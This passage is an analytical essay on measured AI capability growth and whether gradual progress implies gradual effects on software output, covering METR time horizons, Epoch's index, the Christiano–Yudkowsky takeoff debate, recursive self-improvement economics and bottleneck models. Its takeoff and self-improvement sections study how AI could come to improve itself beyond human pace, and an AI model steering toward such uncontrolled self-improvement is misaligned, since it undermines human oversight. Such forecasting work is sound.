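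The chart had no new models for six months after May. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. (Both articles say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven.)

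If a working week is 40 hours, the new figure can be compared with the old ones, but only roughly, because the tasks differ. From Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to GPT-6 Astra in September, the horizon doubled every 4.0 months. Measured from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled every 3.2 months. These rates show no sign of the predicted slowdown and no clear sign that growth was still speeding up.

### Epoch's index and the change of slope in 2024

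The Epoch Capabilities Index, a second measure of capability, combines models' results on many tests into a single score and doesn't depend on timing people. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates an acceleration to April 2024. After that, the best score rose about 90% faster than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch measured a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace had stayed roughly steady.

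Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, and the earlier pace of about eight points a year would mean one roughly every seven and a half months. These are close to METR's own figures for the recent and long-run trends, respectively. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from the models that METR tested. Still, both series suggest that progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at a fairly steady rate.

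The same models improve along a straight line on Epoch's index and along an exponential on METR's scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as a thermometer does, so one more point can't be assumed to always mean the same amount of improvement. If he is right, whether capability grows exponentially depends on the scale chosen. The change of slope is more robust than the exponential in that it appears on both scales, although a different scale could in principle remove it.

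Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026 examining how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

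Whether progress looks smooth also depends on which models are counted. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate. Including Anthropic's unpublished models makes it look like a change of slope instead. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would mean faster progress at Anthropic but not at the frontier.

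The cause of the acceleration matters because a feedback loop in AI research is the most plausible route to faster-than-exponential growth. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning.

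### Did coding agents cross a threshold in late 2025?

Many programmers remember the end of 2025 as a sudden change. Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that the newest models were only incrementally better, but that this had been enough to carry them over an invisible line, so that they could now handle much harder coding problems. That month Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents by December.

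METR's chart shows no jump at that point. Its January estimates put the time horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released in November, an increase of 50%. At the trend rate since 2023, the horizon would have grown by 78% in that time, so Opus 4.5 was slightly below the trend.

Opus 4.6, which followed in February, was ahead of the trend. The trend predicted about 8 hours and METR measured about 12, a lead of roughly 80 days. Given the confidence interval, the model could have been anywhere from a little behind the trend to about a year ahead. A year's lead would have mattered to people working with these tools, but the measurement can't establish it.

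A small gain in reliability can make it worthwhile to delegate a whole task, so Willison's account doesn't require a jump in capability. The software around a model can change too, and Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, automatic checking and other tools that companies combine with the models. Karpathy's figures are one expert's impression of how he divided up his work, not a measure of how much software he finished, and METR's trial of developer speed showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

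People also disagree about when the break came. Epoch's index changes slope in April 2024. Malo and colleagues see a sharp rise in agents' capability around early 2025, when coding agents arrived. METR measures Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, Karpathy's habits changed that December, and the step in the public models appears at Mythos in spring 2026. Some of these dates refer to different things, but one large discontinuity ought to have produced dates that were closer together. The spread suggests fast growth that people noticed at different times, when it began to affect their own work.

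### Two forecasters change their minds

Early in 2026, two researchers who follow these measurements closely decided that they had been too cautious. One of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, had predicted in January that the best 50% horizon on METR-style software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours after seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6.

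The working week that METR reportedly measured in November is close to her original 80th percentile and well below her revised forecast. This suggests that one noisy measurement in February led her to change her forecast a lot, although she had warned against taking the number literally. It doesn't settle which forecast was better, because the year wasn't over and METR had changed its tasks.

Cotra also gave a reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter pieces. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Their horizon would then rise sharply even if the difficulty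 of the individual pieces they could handle rose only gradually. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Her colleague proposes measuring long tasks by the time a large team would need, which would remove some of the apparent acceleration.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Opus 4.5 had exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

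Greenblatt thought his main mistake concerned tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and now put it at about 20 times. As of 1 March, that meant somewhere between a month and several years of human work. For such a task, an agent can write a set of tests and keep changing its program until the tests pass. It will make bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and the agent tries again. Once an agent can recover from most of its mistakes, a longer task mainly means more rounds of the same process, so each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. Greenblatt believes the horizon on these tasks is already growing faster than exponentially.

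He bases this partly on his own trials, which are informal and hard for others to check because he withheld the exact tasks. He set agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem with an easily checked result, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities.

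METR's November update provides similar evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capability may therefore follow several trends rather than one, with the steepest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

Ordinary work inside AI companies falls in between, and the evidence is mixed. Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an expert in the relevant area may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Naam argues that the gap is growing. Greenblatt, writing in March, compared the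 task lengths at which agents succeed half the time. He put the gap at a factor of two or three and did not see it growing rapidly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company's agents improved quickly on longer work. In March they completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. But the October rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

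## Whether gradual precursors imply gradual effects

The measured capability of AI coding tools has grown quickly since 2020, and faster since about 2024, but the measurements don't establish a jump at any date. This may not mean that the amount of software people make with these tools will grow without a jump too. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, argued for years over whether gradual progress in a technology implies gradual effects. They mostly had far more powerful systems in mind, but in September 2021, weeks after OpenAI opened its private test of Codex, they used coding assistants as a test case.

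### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano argues that because worse versions of a thing are easier to build, someone will be able to build a slightly less powerful AI system before anyone can build a very powerful one. In his post *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he adds that the lesser system would have "almost as big an impact". If a system would be worth a huge sum to its owner, an investor could have profited by spending half as much on a weaker one six months earlier and earning money from it in the meantime. So by the time the powerful system exists, its predecessors will already have changed the world a great deal, and it will add comparatively little.

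Christiano turned this into a testable claim that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or 2.8% annual growth. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects growth to stay between 19% and 100% for years before it reaches 100%. He still gives about a one in three chance to a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from minor to overwhelming influence without those intermediate years as a warning.

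"Slow" has an unusual meaning here. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for a change lasting decades or centuries, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. An economy that doubled in four years and then in one would count as slow by Christiano's test, even though it would be growing faster than any in history.

The same test works on software output. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, because in a growing series any four years that include a one-year doubling will also double. The series that grew by 15% a year and then by 80% passes, because four years that straddle the change multiply it by 6.7 if three of them fall after it, and no single year doubles it. If its growth had gone from 15% to 150%, it would have failed, because four years at the old rate multiply it by only 1.75. Neither series has a jump in level,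 so Christiano's test catches abrupt changes of slope that AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would miss in yearly data.

### Ninety-five per cent of the technology

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker precursors usually exist but denied that they have nearly as much effect. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 crucial ideas need not have 95% of the ability, and that one with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before physicists had a critical nuclear pile, they had one that was almost critical, but it produced very little power.

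He also doubted that investors would find every promising route early. He thought important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field, where nobody has invested enough for the precursors to earn money. Society also often rejects partial solutions. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes far longer, and he thought a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations had almost no economic value. Weak systems would then barely affect economic statistics until a system arrived that could act without anyone's permission.

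The point about permission applies poorly to software, since a developer can use a new tool the day it comes out. Yudkowsky himself said that if he had to bet on something making a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex.

He also objects that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, yet feel sudden to everyone who lived through it. The Astral Codex Ten summary illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Because the IQ grows at the same rate in both years, a plot of it would not show the enormous break in the AI's effects.

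Christiano's main reply was to distinguish innovations from industries. An innovation begins as a prototype that does little, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and becomes important only after a long effort to improve it. By then it is an industry in which many people make small improvements, none of which changes the total much. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but pointed out that even they took years of work and an enormous budget from a country that spent heavily on munitions.

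Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument on the other side, but still a weak one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could bring a large gain in an ability that nothing had been optimising. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares this to a company with brilliant products that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally does. Companies that build AI are trying to make it useful, so Christiano expected them to find the easy gains early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved to chip flint and outwit rivals were general enough for it, and he took this to show that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once.

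The reply about usefulness is stronger for coding tools than for AI in general. Companies have tested their models on programming since Codex, they sell them to programmers, and rivals launch competing products within days of one another, so they probably haven't all overlooked a large, easy gain. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later argument for a sudden takeoff, avoids this difficulty by expecting the discontinuity to come from a different kind of AI. It argues that the human brain proves that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists, that researchers have yet to discover it, and that far more efficient AI will emerge suddenly once they do. If so, today's coding tools are not precursors of that AI, and their record is little evidence for or against a discontinuity.

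### How far ahead of its trend was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky and Christiano examined only one case with numbers: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Yudkowsky treated it as a clear break. Christiano compared it with a 2014 chart, made before AlphaGo, which showed Go programs gaining about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of playing strength, based on the handicap that would make a game even.) The early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best program of four years before, and about one of those stones came from extra computing power, so on this measure it was close to the trend.

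Its successor AlphaZero was another eight stones or so better. Christiano first guessed that this put it about six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky objected to the unit, because someone looking back can always search for a measure that makes events look predictable. He asked about Elo ratings, which are based on the results of games. Christiano recalculated with Elo. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so it had made 16 years of progress in five, a lead of 11 years. He reduced this to about ten to account for better hardware and a known exaggeration in ratings that come from self-play.

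On AI Impacts' scale, a moderate discontinuity begins at ten years of progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore both accepted a jump of a size that had once seemed to favour Yudkowsky, but they still disagreed about how often to expect one. Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had been investing in Go. He argued that progress had depended on individual programmers, whom a well-funded laboratory could overtake quickly, and that this would be much harder in a field where many companies already spent billions. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of companies had been investing in better software in 2015, but not in Go software.

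### The Codex exchange

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky said that Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level of ability. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but said it still wasn't useful. He expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, to speed up programming a great deal long before AI became dangerous. He thought Codex's income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. If it reached that level in 2022, it would be below $160 million in 2026, a forecast that sales figures could refute.

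Yudkowsky's forecast allowed a much wider range of outcomes. He would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years, or if it had leapt ahead within two and most programmers had adopted it. The two tried to design a bet in which Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but they couldn't agree on the terms. Both saw problems with using income as the measure. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition between sellers could keep income far below the tools' value to users, and Christiano said that programmers might adopt a tool gradually even if its abilities jumped.

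A week later Ajeya Cotra, who joined the conversation, asked about programmers who were starting to automate routine work with Codex. Yudkowsky thought Codex might matter much more to the economy than her other example, Google's use of AI to manage its own chips. But he guessed that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he said he could easily be wrong. If he was right, software output could jump tenfold and hardly affect the result of Christiano's test when applied to world output. World output is an insensitive measure in any case. If AI made half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper, the whole basket would cost 45% less, and making that half ten thousand times cheaper would only increase the saving to about 50%.

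Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a testable disagreement when they discussed the range of human skill. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would move through this range faster and faster. He said that once Codex was replacing most programmers who earned $50,000 a year, it would soon replace the highest-paid ones. Christiano expected AI to take years to cross that range.

Five years on, the history of coding tools looks more like Christiano's description. Weak assistants came first, people used each generation while the next was in development, and no test of coding ability has shown a lead like AlphaZero's. Christiano also guessed that larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough for further progress, while Yudkowsky expected a major change of architecture. One account attributes the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which is a change of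 training objective.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because Yudkowsky had allowed for almost any path in the short run, so the one that followed is hardly evidence against him. He predicted a break once AI can keep improving without people, and he expected world output to stay on its ordinary course until then. Both men's views imply a calm economy in 2026. But because Yudkowsky committed to so little about the period before the break, the years without one aren't evidence for his view either.

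### Small gains in reliability

A smooth improvement in a tool can by itself have a steep effect in at least two ways. One is that the chances of success at each step of a task multiply. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an agent has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake spoils the result. The agent's chance of completing the task is then its chance per step raised to the 50th power.

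Suppose a developer needs four hours to do the task by hand. Giving it to the agent and checking the result takes her one hour, and if the agent has failed, she does the whole task herself. If the agent's chance of success is p, her average time is 1 + 4 × (1 − p) hours.

| Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Length of task with even odds | Developer's average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
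| 95% | 8% | 14 steps | 4.7 hours |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps | 2.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps | 1.2 hours |

From the first row to the second, success per step rises by four percentage points, and the agent goes from a waste of time to a considerable help. Someone who tracked only the success rate per step would call the improvement incremental. But the error rate falls by a factor of five from the first row to the second and by a factor of ten from the second to the third, so whether the change in the input looks small depends on which rate is charted.

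The effect is steep but continuous. If the per-step error rate starts at 5% and halves every year, success on the 50-step task follows an S-curve, rising from 8% to 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. The task length at which the chance of success is 50% doubles each year, so steady progress against errors would by itself make the time horizon grow exponentially.

In this example the developer breaks even when p reaches 25%, which requires a success rate of 97.3% per step. Below that point she doesn't use the agent, and her output is flat. Just above it she gives the agent every such task, but her output barely changes because the agent saves her almost no time. Her gains grow from zero as the agent improves further. A threshold of this kind produces a jump in usage but only a change of slope in output, so treating usage as a measure of output would wrongly suggest that output had jumped too.

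Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. The formula predicts that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would have only a 25% chance on one twice as long, but the figure is about 40% on the curve that METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5. Because measured success rates fall more slowly than the formula predicts, small gains in reliability should have less dramatic effects on real work than on the imaginary 50-step task.

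### Feedback and the reactor

The other mechanism is feedback. Christiano responded to talk of sudden AI self-improvement by arguing that before any AI is great at improving AI, one will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear reactor, in which splitting an atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Yudkowsky said there is a huge difference in how a reactor behaves at a factor of 0.999 and at 1.001. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows until something stops it if the factor is above 1.

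The arithmetic supports him, but how sudden the change is depends heavily on how long each round takes. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000 times. A reactor can go through that many rounds in moments, but a new generation of AI models takes months. After ten rounds, a factor of 1.001 produces growth of 1%, a factor of 1.1 multiplies the total by 2.6, and a factor of 2 multiplies it by 1,024. For AI, then, a factor barely above 1 would not look like an explosion for a very long time. A sudden break would require a factor well above 1 or much shorter generations.

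Feedback can also have steep effects before it reaches the threshold. Suppose each improvement in a tool helps its makers find k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − k) times the original one. That total is twice the original at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9, and a hundred times at 0.99.

Christiano expected AI research to fall somewhere between these cases. He imagined capability doubling once a year for several years while people did most of the work, then in six months, then in three, as AI took over. He argued that AI should overtake people when it is about as fast as they are, so the first doubling under AI control should take about as long as the last one under human control. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if some slow human step, such as a journal editor's approval, limited the whole process. Christiano answered that he meant the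 speed of the whole process, including any such delays.

### When AI speeds up AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) works out when such a loop can sustain itself. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power for training. On one simple measure, the effort needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since its release, or about 2.5-fold a year.

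A gain in efficiency usually makes the next one harder to find, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. It also makes AI models more capable, which helps with research. Each link in these chains of cause and effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a chain gives the strength of that chain, and adding the results for separate chains gives their combined effect.

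In an invented example, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the flow of new discoveries by 0.4% directly and raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the flow of discoveries by 1%. The total increase in the flow is then 0.4% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.9%. If each 1% gain in capability raised the flow by 1.4% instead, the total would be 1.1%.

Acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds 1 while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. The percentage growth rate then rises as efficiency rises, so growth is faster than exponential. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the percentage rate falls, but progress doesn't stop as a chain reaction would. It can even stay exponential if companies keep adding people and chips, which is how steady progress has worked in older industries from farming to semiconductors. One reader of the early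 essay on Copilot doubted that its feedback loop could meet a similar condition.

Growth looks much the same at first on either side of the threshold. The table assumes that the total elasticity stays constant and that the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| Total elasticity | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Years for three doublings | Years for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
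| 0.5 | 41% longer | 4.4 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | half as long | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Three doublings take 3.2 years at 0.9 and 2.8 years at 1.1. No one could reliably distinguish the two with existing measures of AI progress, so a loop could pass the threshold years before anyone noticed. A loop at 1.5 or 2 would be obvious within a few doublings.

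Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the real feedback loop between AI capability and AI research, measuring capability on Epoch's index. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimated that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, roughly three-fifths of what is needed. They call this estimate rough and note that the return from each point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

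The 9% may well be too high. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, and 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold gain in research productivity every year. Yet the index has risen at a fairly steady pace since 2024. Either new ideas have been getting harder to find almost as fast as the tools have improved, or the engineers' reports overstate how much the tools have raised research productivity overall.

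METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 doesn't establish whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. If AI tools nearly doubled the pace of research only once, the result would be a change of slope. In a self-sustaining acceleration, every gain would raise the pace again without extra computing power, but computing power has been growing. Naam attributes much of the acceleration to rising spending and one company catching up, neither of which requires feedback. His explanation would be hard to maintain after several more years of accelerating progress, or given a measurement that separated research productivity from spending.

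In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one, but ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve, or the feedback loop may run short of computing power for experiments or of good data. The elasticities can also change along the way, so any acceleration could be temporary.

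A loop could also make AI much better at the tasks that improve AI without making it equally good at other valuable work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a related argument against the common assumption that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. Coding would probably gain more than most kinds of work from such a narrow acceleration, since so much AI research consists of writing and testing code. But a model that excels at optimising training runs might still be mediocre at deciding what a hospital's booking system should do.

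### Why the total is smoother than its parts

Both mechanisms have their steepest effect on a single task, user or loop. Software output is a total over millions of tasks, which don't all cross a threshold at the same time. Suppose that developers have equal numbers of tasks with 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 steps. An agent completes 26% of all these tasks at 95% reliability per step, 53% at 99%, and 88% at 99.9%, compared with 8%, 61% and 95% for the 50-step tasks alone. The overall completion rate starts rising earlier and rises more gradually because the agent can already do most of the short tasks while it still fails at most of the long ones.

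Users also differ in how reliable an agent must be before it is useful to them. A student writing a game can put up with an agent that fails half the time, but a bank can't. Agents will start to save time sooner for a developer who checks code quickly than for one who works in an unfamiliar codebase.

How much smoothing this provides depends on how fast the tools improve. If the tasks in some field range from one hour to a hundred, an agent's time horizon has to double 6.6 times to cover the range. That takes nearly four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and just over two if it doubles every four. Faster improvement brings the thresholds closer together in time, so the total can turn sharply upwards without any discontinuity. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden drops. In the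 model it describes, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to 100% in about three years.

The smoothing fails when something makes many people cross the threshold at the same time. Christiano himself thought a sudden takeoff likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. On a smaller scale, a company's output could jump if it banned coding agents for two years while they improved and then allowed them. An entire industry's output could jump if all its companies lifted such a ban at once. Feedback in AI research is also harder to average away than the reliability of a tool, because it operates inside a handful of companies, and when one of them launches a better model, customers everywhere can use it the same week.

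Averaging also assumes that the tasks are independent, so that finishing one adds to the total even if the others are unfinished. This is true of a thousand small scripts written by a thousand people, but not of the parts of a single release, where finished code is of little use until someone has reviewed it.

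## Why bottlenecks can delay a rise in output

Writing, reviewing and testing code depend on one another, so speeding up one stage helps less and less as the slower stages come to take up most of the time. This is the main reason to doubt that software output will rise in step with the tools' capability. Because the slow stages limit output, it could rise steeply later if the tools take over those stages too.

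### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of the argument comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to speed up computers by making many processors work side by side. Gene Amdahl of IBM objected, in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), that some parts of a program have to run one after another, so extra processors can't speed them up. The formula that now carries his name is

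speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

where P is the share of the original time that goes to the part that improves, and N is how many times faster that part becomes. However large N gets, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − P).

Suppose a developer spends half her time writing code and half on everything else, such as working out what users need, reviewing code and shipping it. A tool that doubles her writing speed raises her output by 33%. A second doubling adds 20%, a third 11% and a fourth 6%, and no tool that only writes code can double her output. If the tools doubled in speed every year, their speed would grow exponentially while her output levelled off.

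Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job. Computer scientists later pointed out that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, in which processors can share a larger part of the work. Similarly, a developer with a fast coding agent might rewrite an old program in a modern language, a project that is almost entirely writing code and that she would never have started by hand. If writing code makes up 90% of such a project, the maximum speedup is tenfold instead of twofold. Her output can then grow by more than the law predicts for her old mix of projects, although users may not value the new projects as much.

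### Weak links in economics

Economists reached the same idea in a different way. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. Charles Jones later used such "weak links" to explain differences in economic development. In 2019, he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones applied similar reasoning to AI. They concluded that bottlenecks may hold back growth, but that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

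Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the idea as a formula:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which producers shift the mix of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. When σ is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1, so the tasks are complements.

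If a firm completes 100 units each of two tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives an output of 50. If a machine raises one task to 1,000 units, output rises to 91. Even if the machine supplies that task without limit, output rises only to 100, because it can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task. At this elasticity, unlimited progress on a task that accounts for a share s of spending multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Such progress doubles output if the task accounts for half of spending, but adds only about 2% if it accounts for 2%.

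Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s. People are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened in the American economy if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. In the private business sector, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. The estimate is shaky, because they identified the tasks that firms automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they label the paper preliminary. If the pattern holds for software, an ever faster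 autocomplete would matter much less than tools that take over more stages of development.

In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machines keep improving faster than the people. When machines take over a stage, output therefore starts to grow faster but doesn't jump. This holds only if firms switch as soon as it pays, unlike the company that bans coding agents for two years and then allows them.

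### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to the stages of making software. Their model has six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Above the lowest layer, a developer combines what comes up from the layer below with effort at her own layer:

y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here y is the layer's output, x is the output of the layer below, e is the effort at this layer, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. As before, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, but σ now describes how easily x can replace e. For pull requests, x would be commits and e the work of turning them into a proposal that colleagues can accept.

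AI can add to effort in two ways. It can augment a person, making each hour of her work count for more, as autocomplete does when she writes lines of code. Or it can partly automate a layer by producing the output itself, but in the model this output counts for nothing until a person reviews it. Better AI raises the amount of output a person can review in an hour, and automation is complete only when the output needs no review.

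Now suppose that a tool multiplies the output of one layer by A, while effort at the layers above stays the same. The output of the next layer grows by a factor G:

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The upstream share, θ, is the percentage by which a 1% increase in supply from the layer below would have raised the layer's output before the tool arrived. The higher θ is, the more the layer depends on material from below rather than on the effort people put into the layer itself.

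The researchers estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Assume for illustration that θ is 0.5. If the tools multiply commits by 2.8, roughly the combined effect that Demirer and colleagues measured for all three generations, the formula gives

G = [0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

So a 180% gain in commits becomes a 24% gain at the next layer, about 13% as large. Even an unlimited number of commits would raise that layer's output by only 26%. One layer further up, output would rise by about 10% in either case.

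The gain shrinks at each layer because the effort added there hasn't grown. A reviewer who receives nearly three times as many commits has no more hours to read them. When inputs are complements, most of the loss comes at the first layer above the tool, where a large surplus is nearly useless. The small gain that remains passes more easily through later layers. In the example, once commits have risen 2.8-fold, another 1% increase in commits would raise the next layer's output by only 0.04%. The tools could keep improving at the same pace with almost no visible effect on anything but commits.

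Demirer and colleagues fitted an upstream share of about 0.75, which preserves more of the gain. The 2.8-fold gain becomes 1.52-fold one layer up, where the maximum is 1.59-fold. Even that maximum would become a 1.32-fold gain at the next layer.

### Where a tool enters

A gain that enters near the end of the process passes through fewer layers. The table applies the formula to every layer, using the fitted values of 0.75 and 0.25.

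| Layer where the gain enters | Rise in releases from a doubling there | Rise in releases from an unlimited gain there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 8% | 9% |
| Files | 11% | 14% |
| Commits | 17% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 25% | 32% |
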